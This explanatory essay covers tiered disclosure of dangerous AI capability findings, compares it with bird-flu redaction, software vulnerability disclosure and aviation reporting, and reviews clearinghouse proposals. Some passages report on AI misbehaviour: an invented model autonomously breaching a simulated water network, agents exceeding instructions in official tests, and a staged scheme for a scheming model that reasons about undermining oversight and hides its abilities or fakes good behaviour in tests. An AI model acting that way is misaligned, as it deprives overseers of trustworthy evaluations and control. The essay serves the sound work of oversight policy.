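# Handling sensitive information about AI capabilities and incidents: tiered disclosure, government receiving bodies and strategic ambiguity

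## What counts as sensitive AI information, and who can be told

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some governments and some independent firms test AI models for dangerous abilities. The tests sometimes reveal facts that a criminal or a hostile state would want to know, such as that a model can break into computer networks or give real help with a biological weapon. Someone then has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. The same decision has to be made more quickly after a system has done damage. Most proposals for handling such information are forms of tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different amounts of detail about the same finding at different times. Much of the thinking comes from software security, and parts of it are now in law and official guidance.

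In an invented case, a tester at a firm that evaluates models under contract puts an unreleased model into a simulated copy of a water company's network and instructs it to take control. The model succeeds in six of twenty runs, without human help. The simulation runs the same commercial software that real water companies use, and in two of the six successful runs the model gets in through a flaw the vendor does not know about. It touches nothing outside the simulation, and nobody is harmed. The tester has a capability finding, which is evidence that an AI model can do something with serious consequences, whether or not it has caused harm.

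### Four layers of one finding

The tester's report contains at least four pieces of information: that the capability exists, how strong it is, how the tester elicited it (got the model to show it), and which flaws or targets it exposes. All four carry some information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known, but they differ in how much risk they carry and whom they help.

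Knowing that a capability exists helps nearly every defender. A water company can bring its repairs forward, and another AI developer can run a similar test on its own model. Defenders may also be able to use the model itself, since one that finds flaws to exploit can also find them for repair. An attacker who learns only that the capability exists gets no tool, but does learn that it is possible and worth training, buying or stealing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes a US reporting system and draws on interviews with 66 experts, identifies two conditions that give defenders time: attackers do not yet know of the capability, or they know but cannot get a system that has it. If neither holds, attackers may use the capability before anyone has built a defence.

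Strength covers the attack's success in six of twenty runs, what each run cost, and how well the simulated company guarded its network. Defenders need these details to set priorities, because an attack that works once in a hundred tries on a neglected network calls for a different budget from one that works a third of the time on a well-guarded network. A thief can use the same details to judge whether the model is worth stealing, and a rival government can use them to judge how far behind it is. Blurring the details protects against both uses but makes it harder for defenders to plan around the warning.

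The method of elicitation includes the instructions, the tools the tester supplied and any safeguards the developer switched off. Other testers need it to reproduce the result rather than take the tester's word for it. For attackers, it may be the most lasting gain, because a method can work on a weaker model they already have. *Coordinated Disclosure* notes that scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, may bring out in older models what only the newest seemed able to do. A leaked method can therefore defeat the access condition even while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, secure.

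The particular flaw is the only layer of information that lets anyone repair something specific. It is also the most dangerous in the short run, since an attacker can use it without any AI. Once the vendor has issued a patch and its customers have installed it, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. Security researchers already handle flaws this way through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and then tells the public after a set period. The existence of a capability can't be patched, but it stops being a secret as other developers reach the same level, which *Coordinated Disclosure* expects to keep getting cheaper as algorithms improve and hardware prices fall.

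The separation is never perfect. Telling a newspaper that the test network belonged to a fictional water company reveals something about targets, and an expert can get a hint about the method from the cost per run.

### Who can be told

In most cases, eight kinds of recipient matter: the developer's staff, affected parties, other developers, a civilian receiving body, security agencies, legislators, allied governments and the public.

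The developer's staff can act fastest, by postponing the release, restricting who uses the model, stopping its training, or tightening the security around its weights. They need all four layers to do this. But not every employee needs them, and *Coordinated Disclosure* lists loose internal permissions as one way a capability reaches the wrong hands.

In the invented case, the affected parties are the software vendor and the water companies that rely on it. The vendor needs to know only about the flaw, and could write the patch without learning that an AI model found it. The water companies need the patch and, ideally, should also be told that the capability exists and how strong it is, because patching one flaw does little against a model that can find another.

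Other developers can check whether their own models do the same. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), they can also revise their safety thresholds and emergency plans based on what a competitor has found. But they are still competitors, and an elicitation method may be a trade secret as well as a hazard. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, which the Forum describes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have been exchanging information on flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to the models, and "capabilities of concern", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm to society. Recipients may use the information only for listed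 safety and security purposes. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member firms from the first year but gives no example, so outsiders cannot judge how much information the firms exchange.

A receiving body is the government office that takes in reports, assesses them and passes them on. The nearest American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the AI testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is AI companies' main contact in the federal government. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISSI runs unclassified evaluations, so it could repeat the water-company test, try it on other firms' models and alert the agencies that protect infrastructure. It probably could not do this for many findings at once.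 It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps operators of power, water and other essential systems defend their networks. Its work gives some idea of what those operators could do with a warning. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two mock attacks that CISA staff carried out on organisations that had asked for them. At one, the staff spread through the network and the organisation's security team never noticed. An operator in that condition gains little from an exact account of what a new model can do. It needs basic repairs, which an agency can recommend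 without mentioning what the model can do.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence for the United States and helps to defend its networks, published advice of this kind in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) summarises the advice as keeping an inventory of the network, requiring more than a password to log in, and installing patches. Security agencies, unlike civilian offices, can also find out whether a foreign state has the same capability. But their interests are mixed, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks has its own uses for a model that is good at it. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests that the US government credibly signal to other states that it will not turn such a capability into a weapon.

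Legislators can fund defences, create an oversight body or require reports. To do this, they need to know that a capability exists and how strong it is, but not the method or the flaw involved. Vague warnings don't help them much either. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, told Politico in 2024 that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know which threat or harm a law was meant to stop.

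Allied governments run much the same software on their own water systems, and a warning gives them time to prepare. They already work together on AI security. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes advice that American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies issued together on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Allies may also have information to share. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, and in August 2026 it published a report on agents that had gone beyond their instructions in its own tests, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

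The public is told last because it includes the attackers, and because information can't be taken back once it is published. But the public also includes researchers who might find a mistake in the test, small water companies that no private channel reaches, and the voters the legislators represent.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum presented slides that distinguish "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" by timing, direction and purpose. Officials and companies often use the three terms interchangeably.

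| Activity | What it is | When | Between whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Exchange of safety-relevant knowledge | Continuously | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | Formal notice to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred | Afterwards, within a set period | Usually from industry to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
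| Incident response | Containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering | As soon as someone has identified the incident | Internal teams and affected parties | Containment and repair |

The tester's finding belongs in the first row. If the developer briefs CAISSI, a government office, about it by phone, that is still information sharing, because no event has required the developer to call.

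The distinctions are useful, but they also suit the Forum's members, the companies that drew them and would have to carry out any reporting duties. In the brief that accompanies the slides, the Forum asks for narrow definitions of what firms must report and for most near misses (events that did not become incidents but could foreseeably have done so) to go through voluntary channels. It also asks that sharing information never accidentally trigger a reporting duty. It argues, reasonably, that broad duties make serious reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that firms say less when they fear a penalty. The usual remedy for that fear is a safe harbour, a legal promise that a candid report will not count, or not fully count, against whoever makes it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical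 industries, leaves more open than the Forum's brief does. It treats near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as design choices that suit some circumstances better than others.

The brief is more convincing when it argues that an office's ability to receive reports does not mean it can act on them.

### A finding without a victim or a date

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside the limits its operators had set. The tester's model successfully did what it was told to do within the simulation, so the test was not an incident. If the model had left the simulation and entered a real water company's network, that would have been an incident, and probably also a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US guidance of October 2026 uses this term for significant uninstructed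 actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

Official categories mostly leave that out, because they start from something going wrong. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which was NIST's proposal at the May workshop, divides incidents into two kinds: attacks on AI systems, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The tester's case fits neither, since nobody attacked the model and it harmed nobody. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's later plans keep roughly the same division and add a document on agents that take unintended actions during training and evaluation.

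American law has had the same gap. In a September 2026 explainer, CNA found no broad federal duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that had not yet led to concrete harm. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

Part of the difficulty is that disclosure systems rely heavily on victims, and a capability finding has none. Victims notice harm, complain, sue and talk to reporters, and their losses give a rough measure of how bad the event was. If the developer and the tester keep quiet about a capability finding, the water companies will not know to ask about it.

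A date matters because deadlines need a starting point. US securities rules give a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it has decided that the incident is material to investors. It is much less clear when a deadline should start for the tester's model. The model may have been able to take over the network at an earlier stage of training, when nobody had tried it. Better scaffolding might later raise its successes from six runs in twenty to fifteen with no change to the model, and someone would have to decide whether that is a new finding. It is also unclear whether six successes are enough to count. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure* independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. The paper expects this vagueness to make companies report too much if they fear liability for silence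 and too little if they doubt their legal protection.

A capability finding has no victims, so it is also far easier to keep secret than an incident, which makes secrecy a possible policy. In foreign affairs, strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure what one can or would do. The United States has long left open whether it would fight for Taiwan, so China has to allow for a war with America and Taiwan cannot count on American help. In AI, the uncertainty would be about how capable the leading systems are, and the proposal relevant here would maintain it only for a limited time. A developer might confirm that it tests its models against simulated networks without disclosing the six-in-twenty result.

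## Three older disclosure systems: bird flu research, software flaws and aviation reports

Virologists, software companies and airlines had to decide who should be told about a danger, and when, long before AI developers did. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether partial secrecy works, though each field has features that AI lacks.

### Bird flu: a redaction with no list of readers

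In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier, who led the laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*. US officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse, to review both manuscripts.

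The board's first eight reviewers received the papers by FedEx on 12 October 2011, with orders to destroy them afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. After deliberating for five and a half weeks, the full board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In the terms of the water-company case, the board wanted to reveal that the capability existed and withhold how to elicit it. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication, so it could only make recommendations.

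*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who needed them for their work. The condition was reasonable, since people tracking the virus in birds wanted to know which mutations to look for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had already said in its December statement that the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need (NIH, 2011).

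The government never got the system working. Someone would have had to decide whose credentials counted in many countries and then keep recipients from passing the text on. In a report carried by the public radio station WRVO (2012), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told members in March 2012 that legal and security obstacles, including export-control laws, ruled out sharing the details selectively. Ken Berns, another member, told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

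By then opinion abroad had changed too. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their manuscripts and added data, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further clarification.

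The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help surveillance, and that redaction might damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on. The six dissenters concluded that the Fouchier manuscript would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefit, because existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. In April the health secretary and the head of NIH sided with the majority, according to The Scientist, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

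The reversal is hard to treat as a verdict on secrecy because the board had both come to think the papers less dangerous and learned that redaction could not be made to work. Berns said the second change was the real explanation. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected to how NIH had run the March meeting, accused the agency of "kicking the can down the road". NIH replied that he had seen the draft agenda beforehand and had sent no comments, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Nobody has publicly tied an attack to the papers since, but that is weak evidence that the majority was right, given how few people could have used them.

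Both camps agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive results to selected researchers. Later rules mostly addressed funding decisions instead. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review proposals that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins with any of seven worrying effects, such as making an agent easier to spread. From 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed work that might create a pandemic pathogen, whatever organism it started from. Epstein found only four proposals had gone through that review in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might qualify. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the rule missed most of the work it was meant to cover.

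The current rules, set out in July 2026 in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ban federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in defined ways. A federally funded scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such work can lead to a ban on federal life-science funding of up to five years. The policy is much less strict about publication. Journal editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and a project's risk plan may include warning publishers before submission. The policy contains no system for controlled access to results, fourteen years after the board asked for one. It also does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign country or institution "of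 concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will instead monitor work that combines biology and AI.

A developer that wants to publish a finding but share the elicitation method only with trusted testers faces the same task that NIH failed to complete. It has to name the recipients, find someone to vet them and check export law, preferably before it has a finding to share. Unlike the virologists, it can let outside testers confirm a result by using the model on its own servers, without giving them the weights. A laboratory looking for a dangerous mutation has to know what the mutation is. But the flu papers had to go through two journals, which the government could approach before publication, while an AI developer can publish on its own website within hours.

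### Software flaws: one recipient who can fix the problem

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure mostly avoids the problem of choosing who receives the details, because the vendor alone can fix the flaw for everyone. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several companies use the same faulty code, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which versions it affects, writes and tests a patch, and releases it with a public notice. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time, or a little later to let customers install the patch first.

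The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. By default, CERT publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. For flaws that attackers are already using, it allows seven days. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw. This is tiered disclosure on a timetable, because the public learns that a flaw exists before learning what it is.

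There is decent evidence that publishing a software flaw speeds up its repair. A 2010 study by Ashish Arora and three colleagues used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to compare vendors' behaviour before and after flaws became public. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times. The data came from the early 2000s, and the study measured the effect of publication itself, which is not quite the same as the effect of threatening to publish. Project Zero's records are more direct evidence about the threat. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But this comparison has no control group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

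These methods apply directly to flaws that an AI model finds in ordinary software. In the water-company case, the vendor would get the usual report and deadline. The methods also suit faults in a model's safeguards, which a developer can fix on its own servers but not in copies that others have already downloaded.

Disclosure deadlines work poorly for a general capability, because there is nothing to patch. When the 90 days run out, the danger may be unchanged, except that attackers now know about it. A deadline could still be useful if it gave defenders time for a specific job, such as repairing the flaws the model had already found. But someone would have to choose the job and check that it was done. With an ordinary software flaw, the job is to fix the flaw, and the vendor's patch does that, at least for customers who install it.

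### Flaws that governments keep

Governments also look for software flaws, and sometimes prefer not to report them because a flaw the vendor doesn't know about can give them access to a foreign ministry's computers. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The Obama administration set up the process, but the White House first publicly explained how it worked in a charter published in November 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017).

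An agency that learns of a previously unknown software flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either telling the vendor or keeping the flaw secret. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If the agencies cannot agree, the decision goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, which votes if it has to. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security have seats alongside the Defense Department and the CIA. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

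The charter says that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but outsiders can't easily check whether agencies act on that. The first official figures, released in 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year. The figures did not include the number of flaws it was still withholding.

Whether keeping a flaw secret is reckless depends partly on how soon someone else will find it. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the best-known estimate in 2017. Its researchers, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, obtained more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs written to take advantage of flaws the vendor did not know about. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of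 the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted about a decade or more. Severe flaws did not become public any faster than minor ones.

The RAND study also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk over the first 90 days below 1%. If those numbers are right, telling the vendor quickly protects the public only modestly, because anyone else is unlikely to find the flaw soon.

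These figures may not be right for most software. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, said that in his experience the average life was closer to one year and the maximum was three. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and Android phones, and estimated in 2017 that 15% to 20% of them were independently found by more than one person within a year. A higher rate is unsurprising for that software because so many researchers search it. Lawfare raises a more basic problem, which is that RAND measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secrecy most want to know how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret.

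None of these rates account for theft, which is how the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had relied on it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after it learned that the tool might have been stolen, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, malware called NotPetya also used the tool and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

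The case counts against keeping dangerous tools, but it also shows the limits of disclosure. Windows users had almost two months to install the patch before WannaCry, and the victims were largely those who hadn't done so. An earlier report to Microsoft would have given them more time, but some would probably still not have installed the patch.

Several of these quantities change for an AI capability. RAND collected its data before AI models could search large amounts of code for flaws. Two people who use the same model on the same program may well find the same flaw, so the chance of rediscovery has probably risen. A spy agency that reports a flaw usually loses its access once customers have patched. If it instead reveals that a model can find such flaws, it keeps the model and loses only whatever advantage came from its targets not knowing. That weakens one of the usual arguments for secrecy.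 But the worst case is also worse, because there is no equivalent of the March 2017 patch if someone steals a model's weights.

### Aviation: reports to an agency that cannot punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no regular way for the warning to reach TWA's.

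The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of it because the agency collecting their reports could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had long done aviation research and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but it doesn't see who wrote a report, except in a few excluded cases.

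A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the author with questions. They post the strip back, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. Before a report goes into the public database, they also remove the airline's name and anything else that could identify the people involved. If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. NASA passes reports about accidents or crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

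The pilot can also use the returned strip as evidence to claim limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA later learns of the violation from radar records. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly, and if the pilot had not been found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

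Aviation workers now voluntarily send NASA more than 100,000 reports a year, though some pilots presumably file them to protect their licences rather than to share lessons. NASA warns database users that they can't tell from the counts how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

The separation between receiving reports and punishing people looks easy to copy. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator, so its position is already closer to NASA's than to the FAA's. The immunity is harder to copy because it protects individuals who broke existing rules by mistake, and a capability finding usually involves no broken rule. The developer is more likely to fear a delayed release or a rival's advantage than a fine. Immunity would be more useful for incidents, where a company may have broken a law or a contract.

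Removing names would also achieve much less for AI incident reports than it does for aviation reports. A report about a misread instruction could have come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a detailed account of what a model did would often identify its developer. Even when it didn't, removing the company's name would not make the contents safe to publish. Pilots can read about a confusing approach instruction without putting anyone at risk, but an account of how a model took over a water company's network would be useful to an attacker whether or not it named the developer.

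## Proposals for a government clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities

In 2024, the United States had no office that took reports of dangerous AI capabilities the way NASA takes pilots' reports of near misses, or vendors and CERT take reports of software flaws. That June, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a clearinghouse that would collect capability findings, sort them and pass each to the agencies able to act on it. ("Dual-use" means that the same capability can serve attackers or defenders.) Later proposals mostly keep this arrangement but disagree about who should run the office and how much each recipient should see.

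### How a finding would travel

In this process, finders discover a capability, a coordinator (the proposal's name for a receiving body) receives the report, and defenders act on it. Anyone who tests a model can be a finder, including the developer's staff, a firm under contract, a government evaluator or a researcher with no tie to the developer. In one of the proposal's examples, outside researchers tell the developer, which must then tell the coordinator. If the developer doesn't, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves through a protected whistleblowing channel.

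The trigger for a report is less settled. The proposal takes its examples from a 2023 executive order by President Biden: helping non-experts to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. None of these has a numerical threshold. A companion memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), suggested a simpler rule. Developers would have to report test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The limit could drop to 10^25 if cheaper methods produced equally capable models, or rise to 10^27 if models at the limit turned out to be harmless. This rule makes clear which models are covered, and only a few companies would have any, but it doesn't specify which test results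 are alarming.

The report would list the tests and their results, the safeguards in place, and the computing power behind the model. Kraprayoon and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. This exclusion is sensible, but it could make findings harder to check. If a company reads it broadly and also omits how it elicited the capability, an agency may fail to repeat the result and conclude that the warning was exaggerated.

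The coordinator's staff would check that each report was in the right category and then rank it by urgency. They would base the ranking on a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which gives each flaw an instruction (such as "track", "attend" or "act") instead of a score out of ten. Staff would choose the instruction by asking how easily someone could exploit the capability and how much harm it could do to the public. They would first need to define their terms the same way, because one agency might call a danger "high" if it could kill ten people and another only if it could kill a thousand. Testers with a good record could get an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

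The report would then go to a working group for that kind of danger. The proposal tentatively assigns biological weapons to the health department, cyberattacks to CISA, and nuclear weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads. The coordinator would handle models that act on their own, since no existing agency is clearly responsible for them. Reports of a threat to hundreds of lives or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

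The public would be told last, to give defenders as much time as possible. The proposal has no equivalent of CERT's 45-day disclosure deadline. A capability has no patch on which to base a deadline, but without a deadline nobody outside the process can put pressure on an agency that is slow to act.

In the proposal's example, a developer finds a powerful cyber capability partway through training, CISA confirms it, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws in essential systems. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally good model and achieves almost nothing with it. That timeline is optimistic for repairs, given that one of the organisations in CISA's mock attacks never noticed the intruders on its network.

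Several experts interviewed for the proposal also worried that capabilities can grow in steps too small for any one to set off an alarm. Kraprayoon and colleagues accept this. They describe their system as a "fire alarm" that would catch sudden jumps better than slow gains, and they would add continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger.

### Why reports don't arrive, and who should receive them

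*Coordinated Disclosure* identifies four gaps in how the United States handled dangerous AI capabilities in 2024. Tests were unreliable, and experts did not agree on which results were dangerous. People with findings had reasons not to report them. No agency had the job or the money to pass reports on, and some dangers had no agency responsible for them.

The second gap has several causes. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. Employees and contractors had often signed non-disclosure agreements, and no whistleblower law covered them. Some findings also carried legal risk. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it may have broken secrecy laws. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug could mean making the drug. Because a clearinghouse alone would not remove these obstacles, the proposal asks Congress for legal protection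 as well as an office.

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS already received developers' test results under Biden's order and knew the companies that supply computing power. They warned that a new administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed the best practical reason for choosing BIS. The bureau can also restrict what a company sells abroad, which gives companies a reason not to confide in it.

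The other candidates had different strengths. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had the technical staff and was not a regulator. CISA had experience passing warnings between agencies and private companies, and could hold some meetings in private. The Energy Department had classified testing facilities, but its AI office was much smaller. If Congress did not create a government office, a private body such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, could do part of the work.

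The memo's proposed budget was $8 million a year, four-fifths of CAISSI's entire current funding. It would pay for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. The upper figure, about four reports per working day, seems manageable, but the budget covers sorting reports and doing paperwork, not repeating the tests.

### Deciding what each recipient sees

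Two other papers from 2024 discuss in more detail who should see which information. One sorts the information by subject, and the other by how close a model has come to a dangerous threshold.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, several of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposes that only the government receive details of how a company built and deployed its model. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives companies a reason to join. The copy for competitors could omit the reporting company's name, though the tests it describes might still identify the company.

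The same paper sets four conditions for a government recipient. The recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand what it receives, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to act impartially. Few agencies meet all four conditions, so the paper allows different agencies to receive different kinds of information.

These tiers protect trade secrets better than they protect the public. Much of what an attacker would want is in the wider tier, including evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws. For biological tests, that tier also includes details of scaffolding and fine-tuning, which are part of the elicitation method. The paper requires the outside experts to have very good information security, and it lets a developer share its most dangerous findings with only some agencies. But competitors qualify by sharing their own information, which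 doesn't show that they can protect another company's.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. In their analogy, a thief needs locksmithing skills to open a vault, and needs good hand-eye coordination to learn locksmithing. Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones along a scale that ends at a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards.

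The worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its operators don't share. A model must be able to reason that people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. The ability to hide its capabilities during a test comes later still. When internal tests first revealed a new step, developers would report it to a national AI safety institute, such as UK AISI, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model approached the red line.

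| Scheme | Tier | Example of contents | Recipients and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Development and deployment | Architecture, training data, computing power, planned uses | Government only |
| | Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
| | Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, staff screening | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
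| Pistillo and Stix | Far from the red line | The model can reason that people are able to affect it | AI safety institute, with basic protection |
| | Closer | The model can reason about the need to undermine oversight | AI safety institute, with controlled but unclassified handling |
| | Near the red line | The model can hide its abilities or fake good behaviour in tests | Cleared staff only, with classification if necessary |

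The last three rows simplify the proposal, because Pistillo and Stix do not tie each zone to one level of secrecy. At the top of the scale they would allow a special access programme, which restricts a secret to a named group even among people with clearances. The institutes would also warn their foreign counterparts. Pistillo and Stix suggest doing this with tearlines, an intelligence practice in which the writer of a secret report adds a version that partners can act on without learning the sources or methods.

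Zoning would give defenders the longest warning of these schemes, provided that researchers know the steps in advance. The water-company attack shows how hard that is. Its precursors would include writing code and using network tools, which ordinary AI products already do, so the early zones could produce many reports of little interest. A model might also reach the same result by a route that nobody had mapped. Near the red line, secrecy limits who can read the reports just when more defenders need the warning. Someone would have to write the tearline version quickly, in terms that a water company could use.

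### Proposals after Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities it considered too dangerous for public release. Two years earlier, Kraprayoon and colleagues had found no immediate concern in existing models and had recommended a small system that could grow. The proposals that followed Mythos treat the danger as already present, and two of them give the intelligence agencies a much larger role.

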